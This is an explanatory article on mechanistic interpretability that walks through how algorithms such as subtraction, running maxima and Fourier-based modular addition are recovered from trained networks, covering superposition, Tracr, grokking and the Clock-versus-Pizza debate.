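# Reading algorithms out of trained neural networks

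## What does it mean to say that a trained network contains an algorithm?

A neural network is a program made almost entirely of arithmetic. It multiplies numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the totals, many times over. Programmers decide how the arithmetic is laid out, but training sets the numbers to multiply by, which are called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Nobody writes a procedure for adding integers or closing brackets into such a system, yet researchers have found procedures inside some trained networks that are short enough to write on a page. The research that looks for such procedures is called mechanistic interpretability. In their review of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define it as the study of a network's inner computations, aimed at turning them into algorithms that people can follow.

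That definition assumes that the network contains an algorithm. Whether it does depends on what counts as containing one, and the issue is easiest to see in a very small network.

### A network with ten weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published a set of tiny trained networks. One of the networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* takes two numbers, one after the other, and reports which position holds the smaller. It is a recurrent network (RNN), meaning that it reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state forward. Here the hidden state is a pair of numbers, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. When an input *x* arrives, the network replaces them:

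- new *a* = max(0, −*a* + *b* + *x*)
- new *b* = max(0, *a* − *b* − *x*)

After the last input, the network computes a score of *a* − *b* for the first position and *b* − *a* for the second, and its answer is the position with the higher score. The function max(0, …), which turns negative totals into zero, is called ReLU. Each plus or minus sign in front of a letter stands for a weight of +1 or −1. Two weights apply to the input, four connect the old hidden state to the new one, and four connect the hidden state to the scores.

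Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 5. After the 3, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0. After the 5, *a* is max(0, −3 + 5) = 2 and *b* is max(0, 3 − 5) = 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position, which holds the smaller number. These intermediate values are activations, which change with the input, while the weights stay the same. The tutorial *Explaining RNNs without neural networks* compares the hidden state to a local variable in an ordinary program, which holds a partial result and which training does not adjust.

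ARC set these weights by hand after studying a trained version, and the resulting network gives the right answer every time. When ARC rescales the trained version's neurons, the weights have the same pattern of signs as the hand-set ones, but their sizes are less regular. The trained version gives a wrong answer about once in 13,000 tries.

Training finds the weights by gradient descent. It starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples and measures an error, which in this case shrinks as the right score rises relative to the wrong one. It then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would lower the error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. With scores of 2 and −2, the error is about 0.018. If the weight connecting *a* to the first score increased from 1 to 1.1, that score would be 2.2 and the error would fall to about 0.015, so gradient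 descent would raise this weight slightly. Training repeats such steps over many examples, without any instruction to compare or subtract.

The ten weights nonetheless implement subtraction. After the first input, *a* − *b* equals that input, whether it was positive or negative. After the second step, *a* therefore holds the second number minus the first, if that is positive, and *b* holds the first minus the second, if that is positive. The scores are the two differences. So the network subtracts one number from the other and bases its answer on the sign of the result. Anyone can work this out from the weights without running the network.

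### Functions, algorithms and lookup tables

A function assigns an output to each input. An algorithm is a series of steps that produces that output, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

Different algorithms can give the same answer for every input, so someone who sees only the inputs and answers cannot tell which one is being used. For example, one way to find the largest number in a list is to scan from left to right and keep the largest number so far. For 4, 9, 2, 7, the scan holds 4, then 9, 9 and 9. Another way is to run a knockout tournament, in which 9 beats 4, 7 beats 2, and then 9 beats 7. Both methods make 1,023 comparisons on a list of 1,024 numbers. The scan has to make them one after another, but the tournament can finish in ten rounds if the comparisons within each round happen at the same time.

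ARC found something very close to the scan in a larger network, which has 432 weights and locates the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Two of its sixteen hidden neurons (a neuron is one of the individual numbers that a layer computes), *p* and *q*, form a nearly separate unit. At each input *x*, *p* becomes *p* + *q*, and *q* becomes max(0, *x* − *p* − *q*). On 4, 9, 2, 7 the pair goes through (0, 4), (4, 5), (9, 0) and (9, 0). The sum *p* + *q* is the largest number so far, and *q* is the amount by which the newest number exceeded the previous largest. (If every input is negative, the sum stays at zero.) The real weights match this description only approximately. ARC could explain three more neurons in a similar way, but most of the other eleven have dense connections that nobody has explained, so the network as a whole is only partly understood.

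A lookup table is the opposite extreme. A table of maxima for every list of ten digits would have ten billion rows and compute the same function as the scan on those lists, but it would have no row for a list of eleven. Networks can do something similar when they memorise their training examples.

A trained network contains an algorithm if training has configured its general machinery into a more specific procedure, built from small steps that each depend on few inputs. This is a stronger claim than calling the network a program, which is true even with random weights because the forward pass, the run from input to output, executes on a computer. The weights are like the wiring an engineer adds to a chip that leaves the factory as a uniform grid of logic elements, turning it into a particular circuit. A lookup table does not qualify as an algorithm in this sense because its only step takes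 in the entire input at once. The scan qualifies because each step uses only one new number and one old result, and it works on lists of any length because it repeats the same step.

Some researchers extend the claim to deep learning in general. They hypothesise that gradient descent works as well as it does because it amounts to program synthesis, a search for a simple program that accounts for the data. The ideal form of this search is Solomonoff induction, a theory from the 1960s that covers every possible program and gives more weight to short ones. No computer can carry it out, and even the approximations take exponential time. Gradient descent would have to find similar programs with much less computation.

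There is indirect evidence that training prefers simple programs. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that an image classifier which does well on new photographs can also memorise a training set with random labels. The network therefore has room for a large lookup table, yet it generalises when trained on real data. A preference for simple programs would explain this, because real labels, unlike random ones, have a short explanation. There is also direct evidence, most notably from a small transformer that first memorised sums in modular arithmetic and later computed them using trigonometry.

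But the hypothesis has two large gaps. First, "the program this network runs" has no agreed mathematical definition, because weights can change gradually from implementing one program to implementing another, with no point that marks where the first program ends. Second, no one has explained why the small downhill steps of training should find short programs when explicit searches for them are hopelessly slow. Clean examples are also rare. Advocates reply that researchers may be examining networks at the wrong level, much as probing a microprocessor's transistors would reveal little about a video game. That may well be right, but it only explains why evidence is missing and isn't evidence for the hypothesis.

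### Features and circuits

Much of the vocabulary for searching networks for algorithms comes from *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In their terms, a feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give a more formal version, in which the network is a graph with neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and a circuit is a subgraph that carries out one coherent computation.

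The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are an example. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. A curve detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights. When Olah and colleagues plotted this grid for two detectors of the same orientation, the positive weights lay along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron thus adds up the signals for short pieces of curve that line up along a longer one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they reduce the later neuron's response. Elsewhere in the network, a car detector combines wheels in the lower part of its input area with car windows in the upper part.

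Olah and colleagues concluded from examples like these that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights." To support this for curve detection, they set all the weights by hand based on their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. They also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and called their general claims about features and circuits speculative. The curve circuit is good evidence that some parts of a working vision model have a readable procedure, but it doesn't show how much of the model does.

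### Why single neurons are often the wrong unit

Weights are harder to read because many neurons stand for more than one feature. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each stand for five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between features, and nobody can interpret those relations one by one.

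The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons. Red is the point (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), which gives three arrows spread evenly around a circle. Neither neuron stands for a single colour, since both are active for green and for blue. To read the colours back out, one multiplies the coordinates of the stored point by those of each colour's arrow and adds the products. For pure red this gives 1 for red and −1/2 each for green and blue. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves exactly red. For red and green together the values are 1/2 for red, 1/2 for green and −1 for blue, so after ReLU the right two colours remain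 at half strength.

The scheme fails when all three colors are present. Equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel to (0, 0), and one shade of salmon lands on the same point as a dark red. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that gradient descent finds such arrangements unaided. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

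Larger layers can represent far more features because, although a space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. The limit is on how many features can be active at once. For a simplified model with *n* features and *d* neurons, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the active features can almost always be recovered when the number typically active is at most on the order of *d*/log *n*. If recovery must work for every possible combination, they guarantee it only for up to the order of √*d* active features.

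Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far their toy results carry over to real networks. There is now some evidence that they do. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B that decomposed the activations into overlapping, interpretable features. Anyone who wants to read an algorithm out of a network therefore usually has to find the right directions before they can interpret the weights between them.

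### Programs compiled into weights

One can also start with a known algorithm and put it into a network's weights. Most such work concerns the transformer, the design behind large language models.

A transformer processes all positions of a text at the same time. Each position has its own list of numbers, and each layer in turn reads from these lists and adds to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every other position, then adds in a weighted average of the information from those positions. Between the attention layers, MLP layers transform the numbers at each position separately by multiplying them by weights, applying ReLU or a similar function, and multiplying by weights again.

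Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, turned this description into a small programming language, RASP. An elementwise operation changes each position independently, as an MLP layer does. Two other operations, *select* and *aggregate*, together act like an attention head. *Select* chooses which positions each position reads from, and *aggregate* averages the values at those positions. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

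Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that translates RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx" it runs as follows.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
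|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled transformer has fourteen numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, which consists of the letter, the position and some constants. An MLP layer writes is_x into the thirteenth. An attention head then averages is_x over the current and earlier positions, weighting them equally, and writes the result into the fourteenth. This network clearly contains an algorithm, because every number has a known meaning.

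Trained networks are less tidy than those compiled by Tracr, which gives each variable its own dimensions, with no superposition. RASP also cannot express a probability distribution over the next word, which is what a language model produces. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way. Compiled networks prove that transformer weights can hold a given algorithm, but they don't show which algorithms gradient descent produces.

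Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks for which they had written RASP programs. For reversing a sequence, the attention pattern in the second layer matched their program, while the first layer seemed to obtain the sequence's length in some other way. Their sorting program finds each item's place by comparing it with the other items, which takes two layers, but transformers with a single layer sorted almost as well. These averaged 99.0% accuracy, or 99.9% with a second attention head and a wider residual stream. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the whole input, from which Weiss and colleagues inferred a version of bucket sort, in which the network counts how often each symbol occurs and each position then works out its own output from the counts. This is possible because the training data used a small, fixed alphabet, which their own program does not require.

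Something similar happened when Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions, penalising any departure from the original's layer-by-layer outputs. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position of an item, while the compressed version apparently stored the target position as a single number.

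## How was an algorithm for modular addition read out of a network?

The best-known algorithm recovered from a trained network does modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face, where 11 + 2 is 1. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. In 2022 Neel Nanda trained a small transformer on this task and worked out from its weights how it gets the answers. Unlike the sorting networks that Tracr compiles, this network started from random weights, and Nanda had not thought of its method before finding it in the network.

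*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) gave the first account of the algorithm a network learned for modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested that account much more thoroughly and is the founding example of reading an algorithm out of a trained neural network.

### Grokking

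A strange delay in learning drew Nanda to the task. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, had trained small transformers on operations such as division modulo 97, using half of the possible problems as training examples. Accuracy on those examples was close to perfect within 1,000 training steps, but took nearly a million steps to get that high on the other half. For about the first 100,000 steps, the network showed very little sign of generalising.

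Power and colleagues called the late jump "grokking". According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, they found it by accident when a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. When they plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a circle, but the researchers did not work out what the network did with the circle.

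Nanda and colleagues used a simpler network. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, or about 3,800 pairs. The input is *a*, *b* and an equals sign. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The network has a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. At the equals sign, it produces 113 scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer *c*. The candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer.

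Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through all the training pairs. Each step adjusted the weights to reduce the error, or loss, and also shrank them all slightly towards zero, a common technique called weight decay. By about epoch 1,400 the network had memorised the training pairs, but its loss on the other pairs was still high. Its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

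### From addition to rotation

The network turns addition into rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, turning *a* steps from 0 and then *b* more steps leads to the position of *a* + *b* modulo 113, because a full turn leads back to 0.

A position on a circle has two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. The network uses several circles, each with its own frequency, a whole number *k*. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle when *k* = 1, but when *k* = 14 each number is 14 places further round than the one before, so the numbers occupy the same 113 points in a different order.

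For each frequency, the steps are:

1. The embedding, which is the table of weights that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these together and combine the products, following the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:
   - cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
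   - sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. The output weights score each candidate *c* by how close it is to that position:
   - cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)
4. The output weights also add up the scores from all the frequencies.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of 113, meaning *c* is the right answer. This method is more complicated than an ordinary program, which needs only an addition and a remainder, but it suits a machine built from multiplication by fixed weights.

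Step 1 is easy because there are only 113 possible inputs, so the embedding can store a value for each and the network doesn't have to compute a cosine. Steps 3 and 4 are also easy, since cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers that can serve as weights. Step 2 is hard because it multiplies one activation by another.

Nanda and Lieberum found that the network multiplies waves in two places, the attention heads and the MLP layer. Each attention head multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, the information and the weight are both waves of the same frequency, so the result includes products such as cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*). The other two heads just make the waves larger. The MLP layer gets its products from the bend in ReLU, which has an effect roughly similar to squaring. Squaring cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*) gives the product 2cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) along with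 some other terms.

The 2023 paper did not fully explain how the other terms cancel. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this for a simpler network with two layers and no attention. Each neuron works at one frequency, and the neurons that share a frequency have starting angles spread evenly around the circle. Every neuron gives a noisy signal in favour of the right answer, but the noise differs between neurons and largely cancels when their signals are added. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote and prove that it singles out the correct sum.

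### Adding 5 and 4 on a circle of seven

The whole procedure fits on paper if the modulus is 7. The sum of 5 and 4 is then 2. With *k* = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The embedding supplies these coordinates:

- for 5, cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975
- for 4, cosine −0.901 and sine −0.434

The identities in step 2 give:

- cosine of the sum: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222
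- sine of the sum: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

Apart from a rounding error, these are the coordinates of 2. No step subtracted 7.

Step 3 then compares this point with each candidate. For *c* = 3, whose cosine is −0.901 and sine 0.434, the score is (−0.222)(−0.901) + (0.975)(0.434) = 0.623. The correct answer, *c* = 2, has the highest score, 1, but the scores for *c* = 1 and *c* = 3 are fairly close to it.

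### Why one frequency is not enough

Other frequencies put the numbers in a different order, so they have different runners-up. These are the scores for 5 + 4 at all three frequencies available with a modulus of 7:

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
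| *k* = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Any one frequency alone puts the right answer ahead by 0.38. The three together put it ahead by 3.5, because only the right answer scores high at all three.

The problem is much worse at modulus 113, where a single frequency gives the right answer a score only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, higher than the next-best answer. The network could in principle widen that gap by scaling up its scores, but to match the loss it actually reached, it would have to multiply them by about 10,000, and weight decay discourages the large weights this would require.

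Choosing a different single frequency does not help. Since 113 is prime, every frequency spreads the 113 possible answers over the same 113 points on the circle, so the gap to the nearest wrong answer stays the same, although a different wrong answer is nearest. At frequency 14, the wrong answer nearest on the circle differs from the right one by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one place short of a full circle.

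The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the second wave eliminates it. A candidate that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those frequencies, but well below zero at frequency 52. If all five waves count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

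### Waves in the embedding

Correct answers alone cannot show which procedure a network uses, so Nanda and colleagues gathered several kinds of evidence, each supporting a different part of their account.

The first clue was in the embedding. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves. Across the 113 inputs, these waves can have 56 different frequencies, and an embedding without any periodic pattern would contain a bit of each. This one had only six of notable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The attention patterns and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as *a* and *b* changed. This explained the circles that Power and colleagues saw, since plotting a cosine against a sine of the same frequency produces a circle.

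This is strong evidence for step 1, because the pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance. It doesn't show what happens to the waves afterwards, and researchers later found networks that start with the same waves but combine them differently.

### Coefficients in the weights

The weights that lead from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits form a table of 57,856 numbers. Nanda and colleagues showed that the table can be rebuilt almost exactly from ten patterns, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the table's overall size. Step 3 predicts this result, which they found in the weights without running the network.

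Each of the ten patterns reads one particular combination of neurons. To see what those combinations contain, the researchers did have to look at activations, across the possible pairs of inputs. The combination that feeds cos(*wc*) at frequency 14 came out as

44.6 cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

plus smaller terms. The identity for cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these are very close to that. For all ten combinations, a single term of the predicted form explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation. This is the best evidence for step 2, since it is hard to see why the coefficients would match so well if the network were doing something else.

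Individual neurons fit less closely. Waves of a single frequency and their products explain more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons, and 85% or less in the other 79.

### Removing frequencies

A pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers. Ablation tests for this by removing or overwriting part of the computation. The intact network had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ (the loss is close to zero when the network gives the right answer with near certainty). Nanda and colleagues made these changes, among others:

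| Change | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Remove any one of the five key frequencies from the logits | rises significantly |
| Remove any one of the other 51 frequencies | no harm |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies | falls by 70% |
| Replace the 433 well-described neurons with their formulas | rises by 3% |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons described above | falls by 50% |
| Remove only those ten combinations | rises to 5.27 |

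A loss of 5.27 is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 candidates the same score. So the network depends on these ten combinations and on almost nothing else from its neurons. The improvements are small in absolute terms, because the loss was already tiny and the network's answers were already correct, but they suggest that whatever lies outside the key frequencies is mostly noise.

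The researchers also replaced the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines, cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), and fitted the five weights to the network's output. This formula, with five adjustable parameters in place of the network's many thousands, reduced the loss to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The researchers repeated the main tests on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network used three or four key frequencies, which varied from network to network. Removing a network's key frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11.

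### Watching the algorithm form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network uses, they could go back to saved copies from earlier in training and check how far the algorithm had developed. They called the resulting figures progress measures, meaning quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour. There were two main ones:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only the key frequencies. It is low if the wave algorithm already works, even if other parts of the network are getting in its way.
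- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the logits lose the key frequencies and keep everything else. It is low if the network gets those pairs right from memory, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the waves.

They divided training into three phases:

| Epochs | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | falls | stays high | stays high |
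| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs in the middle of training, the network's ordinary loss barely moved on either the training pairs or the unseen ones, even though the network was switching from memory to a calculation with waves. It was making this switch even for pairs it had already memorised. Nanda and Lieberum report that the embedding was already concentrating on a few frequencies at epoch 7,000, some 2,000 epochs before the jump.

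Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped last because the network still held the memorised material. For those pairs, this material produced wrong contributions that outweighed the waves, and accuracy rose only as weight decay removed the memorised material. The steady progress also counts against an earlier suggestion that grokking happens when a network drifts at random among solutions that fit its training data until it finds one that generalises.

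These measures can be used only after someone has analyzed the finished network to learn which frequencies matter. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could partly avoid this by computing the excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the highest, but that still requires knowing that the solution involves waves. They also say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### Why memorising gave way

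Nanda and colleagues explain the switch by the total size of the weights each solution needs. For memorising, this total grows with every additional training pair, while for the wave algorithm it stays the same. Memorising is quicker to learn because it does not need several parts to work together before any of them is useful. So the network memorises first, and weight decay then pushes it towards the solution with smaller weights.

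Their experiments with the amount of data fit this well. Networks trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs grokked. Those trained on 60% or more generalised immediately, and those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. The modulus matters for the same reason. With a modulus of 53, there are fewer pairs to memorise, and the network generalised only when the researchers made weight decay five times as strong. With a modulus of 401 and the usual 30% of pairs, it generalised immediately.

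The role of weight decay is less settled. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking on this task without weight decay or some substitute, but Power and colleagues had used no weight decay in their million-step run. Nanda and colleagues speculate that sudden spikes in the loss, which other researchers had observed in runs without weight decay, have a similar effect.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a study by Manir and Rupa in which too little weight decay left the network able only to memorise examples, while too much kept it from forming the representation it needed to generalise. He and colleagues also attribute grokking to competition between the loss and weight decay, but they divide the process differently, into memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation.

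### What made this case easy

Less than a year after the 2023 paper, Nanda posted a review of it. He was proud of the work and thought its main contribution was proving that people can recover a non-trivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He noted that many papers cite it to show that the field exists. But he thought people often overrate the results, and that this case had been "unusually easy".

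The algorithm was easier to find because the network was small and had only one job. The researchers knew the correct answer for each of the 12,769 possible inputs and could check them all. The task is also cyclic, and mathematicians have long used the Fourier transform to study cycles. Nanda wrote that his techniques were too specific to modular addition to be very useful on real models, although he hoped they might help explain how language models add.

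The network also had far more neurons than it needed. Nanda and Lieberum point out that many of them do roughly the same thing, whereas a language model can always use spare capacity. This redundancy probably made the structure easier to spot.

Nanda was equally cautious about grokking. He described it as a fragile state that appears only when the settings are just right and training repeats the same data many times, whereas large language models rarely train on the same text twice. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had shown in *Omnigrok* that changing the settings could induce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminate it on mathematical tasks like this one. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything networks now do.

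Nanda also warned that people who are impressed by the modular addition result tend to underestimate how much harder it is to interpret a real model, even a language model with a single layer.

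## Does training find the same algorithm every time?

Every modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used waves, but the set of frequencies differed from network to network. Whether these networks share one algorithm or use several affects how far findings from one can be reused on another. If every training run produces a different algorithm, researchers have to repeat the analysis for each network.

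Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions. In the strong version, the same features and circuits appear in all networks trained in similar ways. In the weak version, the networks share underlying principles, but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that if only the weak version holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

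Whether training finds the same algorithm every time is still an open question for language models, according to *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026). When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, they typically don't know whether it also exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium or in a copy trained from a different random seed, which sets the starting weights. *Position* (2026) criticizes most work in the field for leaving this kind of question unanswered. Small networks are easier to compare because researchers can train dozens of them and analyze each one.

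### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed to give every position the same weight. Fixing the attention removes one of the two places where Nanda and Lieberum had seen waves multiplied. Both kinds of network learned the task perfectly and usually placed the numbers on circles.

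Zhong and colleagues gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, which adds the angles of the two inputs. They argued that the networks with constant attention use a different algorithm, the "Pizza", which averages the two points.

A clock face shows why averaging works. The midpoint of the straight line from 1 to 4 lies inside the circle, in the direction of half past two. The midpoint between 2 and 3 lies in the same direction but further out. The midpoint between 11 and 6 lies on the other side of the centre, towards half past eight. All three pairs add up to 5 on the clock, and their midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every possible answer has its own line, and the areas closest to each line look like two opposite slices of pizza. The network only has to find which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

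In formulas, with *w* = 2π*k*/59 for a circle of frequency *k*, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)).

This contains half the angle the network needs. Absolute values fix that, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. They also make the two ends of a line equivalent. The two algorithms then give candidate *c* these scores:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))
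- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, so they can't be used to tell the sums, 8 and 10, apart. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, so a Pizza network needs several circles that fail on different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues cut down one such network, its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. A Clock network with three circles scored 100%.

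They used two main tests to tell the algorithms apart:

- *Gradient symmetry.* The Pizza starts from the sum of the two points, so nudging either point in the same direction has the same effect on the scores. In the Clock, which multiplies, the effect of nudging one point depends on where the other is. The similarity between the two effects was 99.37% in the network with constant attention and 33.36% in the one with ordinary attention.
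- *Distance irrelevance.* In the Pizza, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. The test measures how much that score still varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. The result was 0.17 for constant attention and 0.85 for ordinary attention.

Once the researchers had isolated a circle, the Pizza formula also explained about 99.2% of the variation in the first network's scores, compared with about 75.4% for the Clock formula.

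Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions to see what determines whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a higher share before it changed. Their explanation is that attention supplies the multiplication the Clock needs, while ReLU layers easily produce the absolute values the Pizza uses, since max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) = |*x*|, and that widening the layers strengthens the ReLU computation relative to attention.

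These two algorithms cover only part of what training produced. Among one-layer transformers that solved the task, only 34.31% met the researchers' strict standard for circular embeddings. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. In some of the rest, the embeddings placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later.

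Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and studied all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. A Clock should produce a ring at this point, because it has already added the angles. Both networks instead produced the same filled disc, the shape that averaging gives, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

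That is good evidence that the two networks feed the same kind of information into their neurons. The final scores still differ (0.17 versus 0.85), so the networks may share a first step but do different things afterwards.

### Networks that combine rearrangements

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. One element changes nothing when combined with any other, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and the result of a chain of combinations doesn't depend on which neighbouring pair is combined first.

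The six ways to rearrange three cards also form a group. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives BCA. Doing the swaps in the other order gives CAB, so order matters here, unlike in addition.

Much of the research uses S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as applying both in turn. Of the 14,400 possible pairs, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses 40% for training and the remaining 8,640 for testing.

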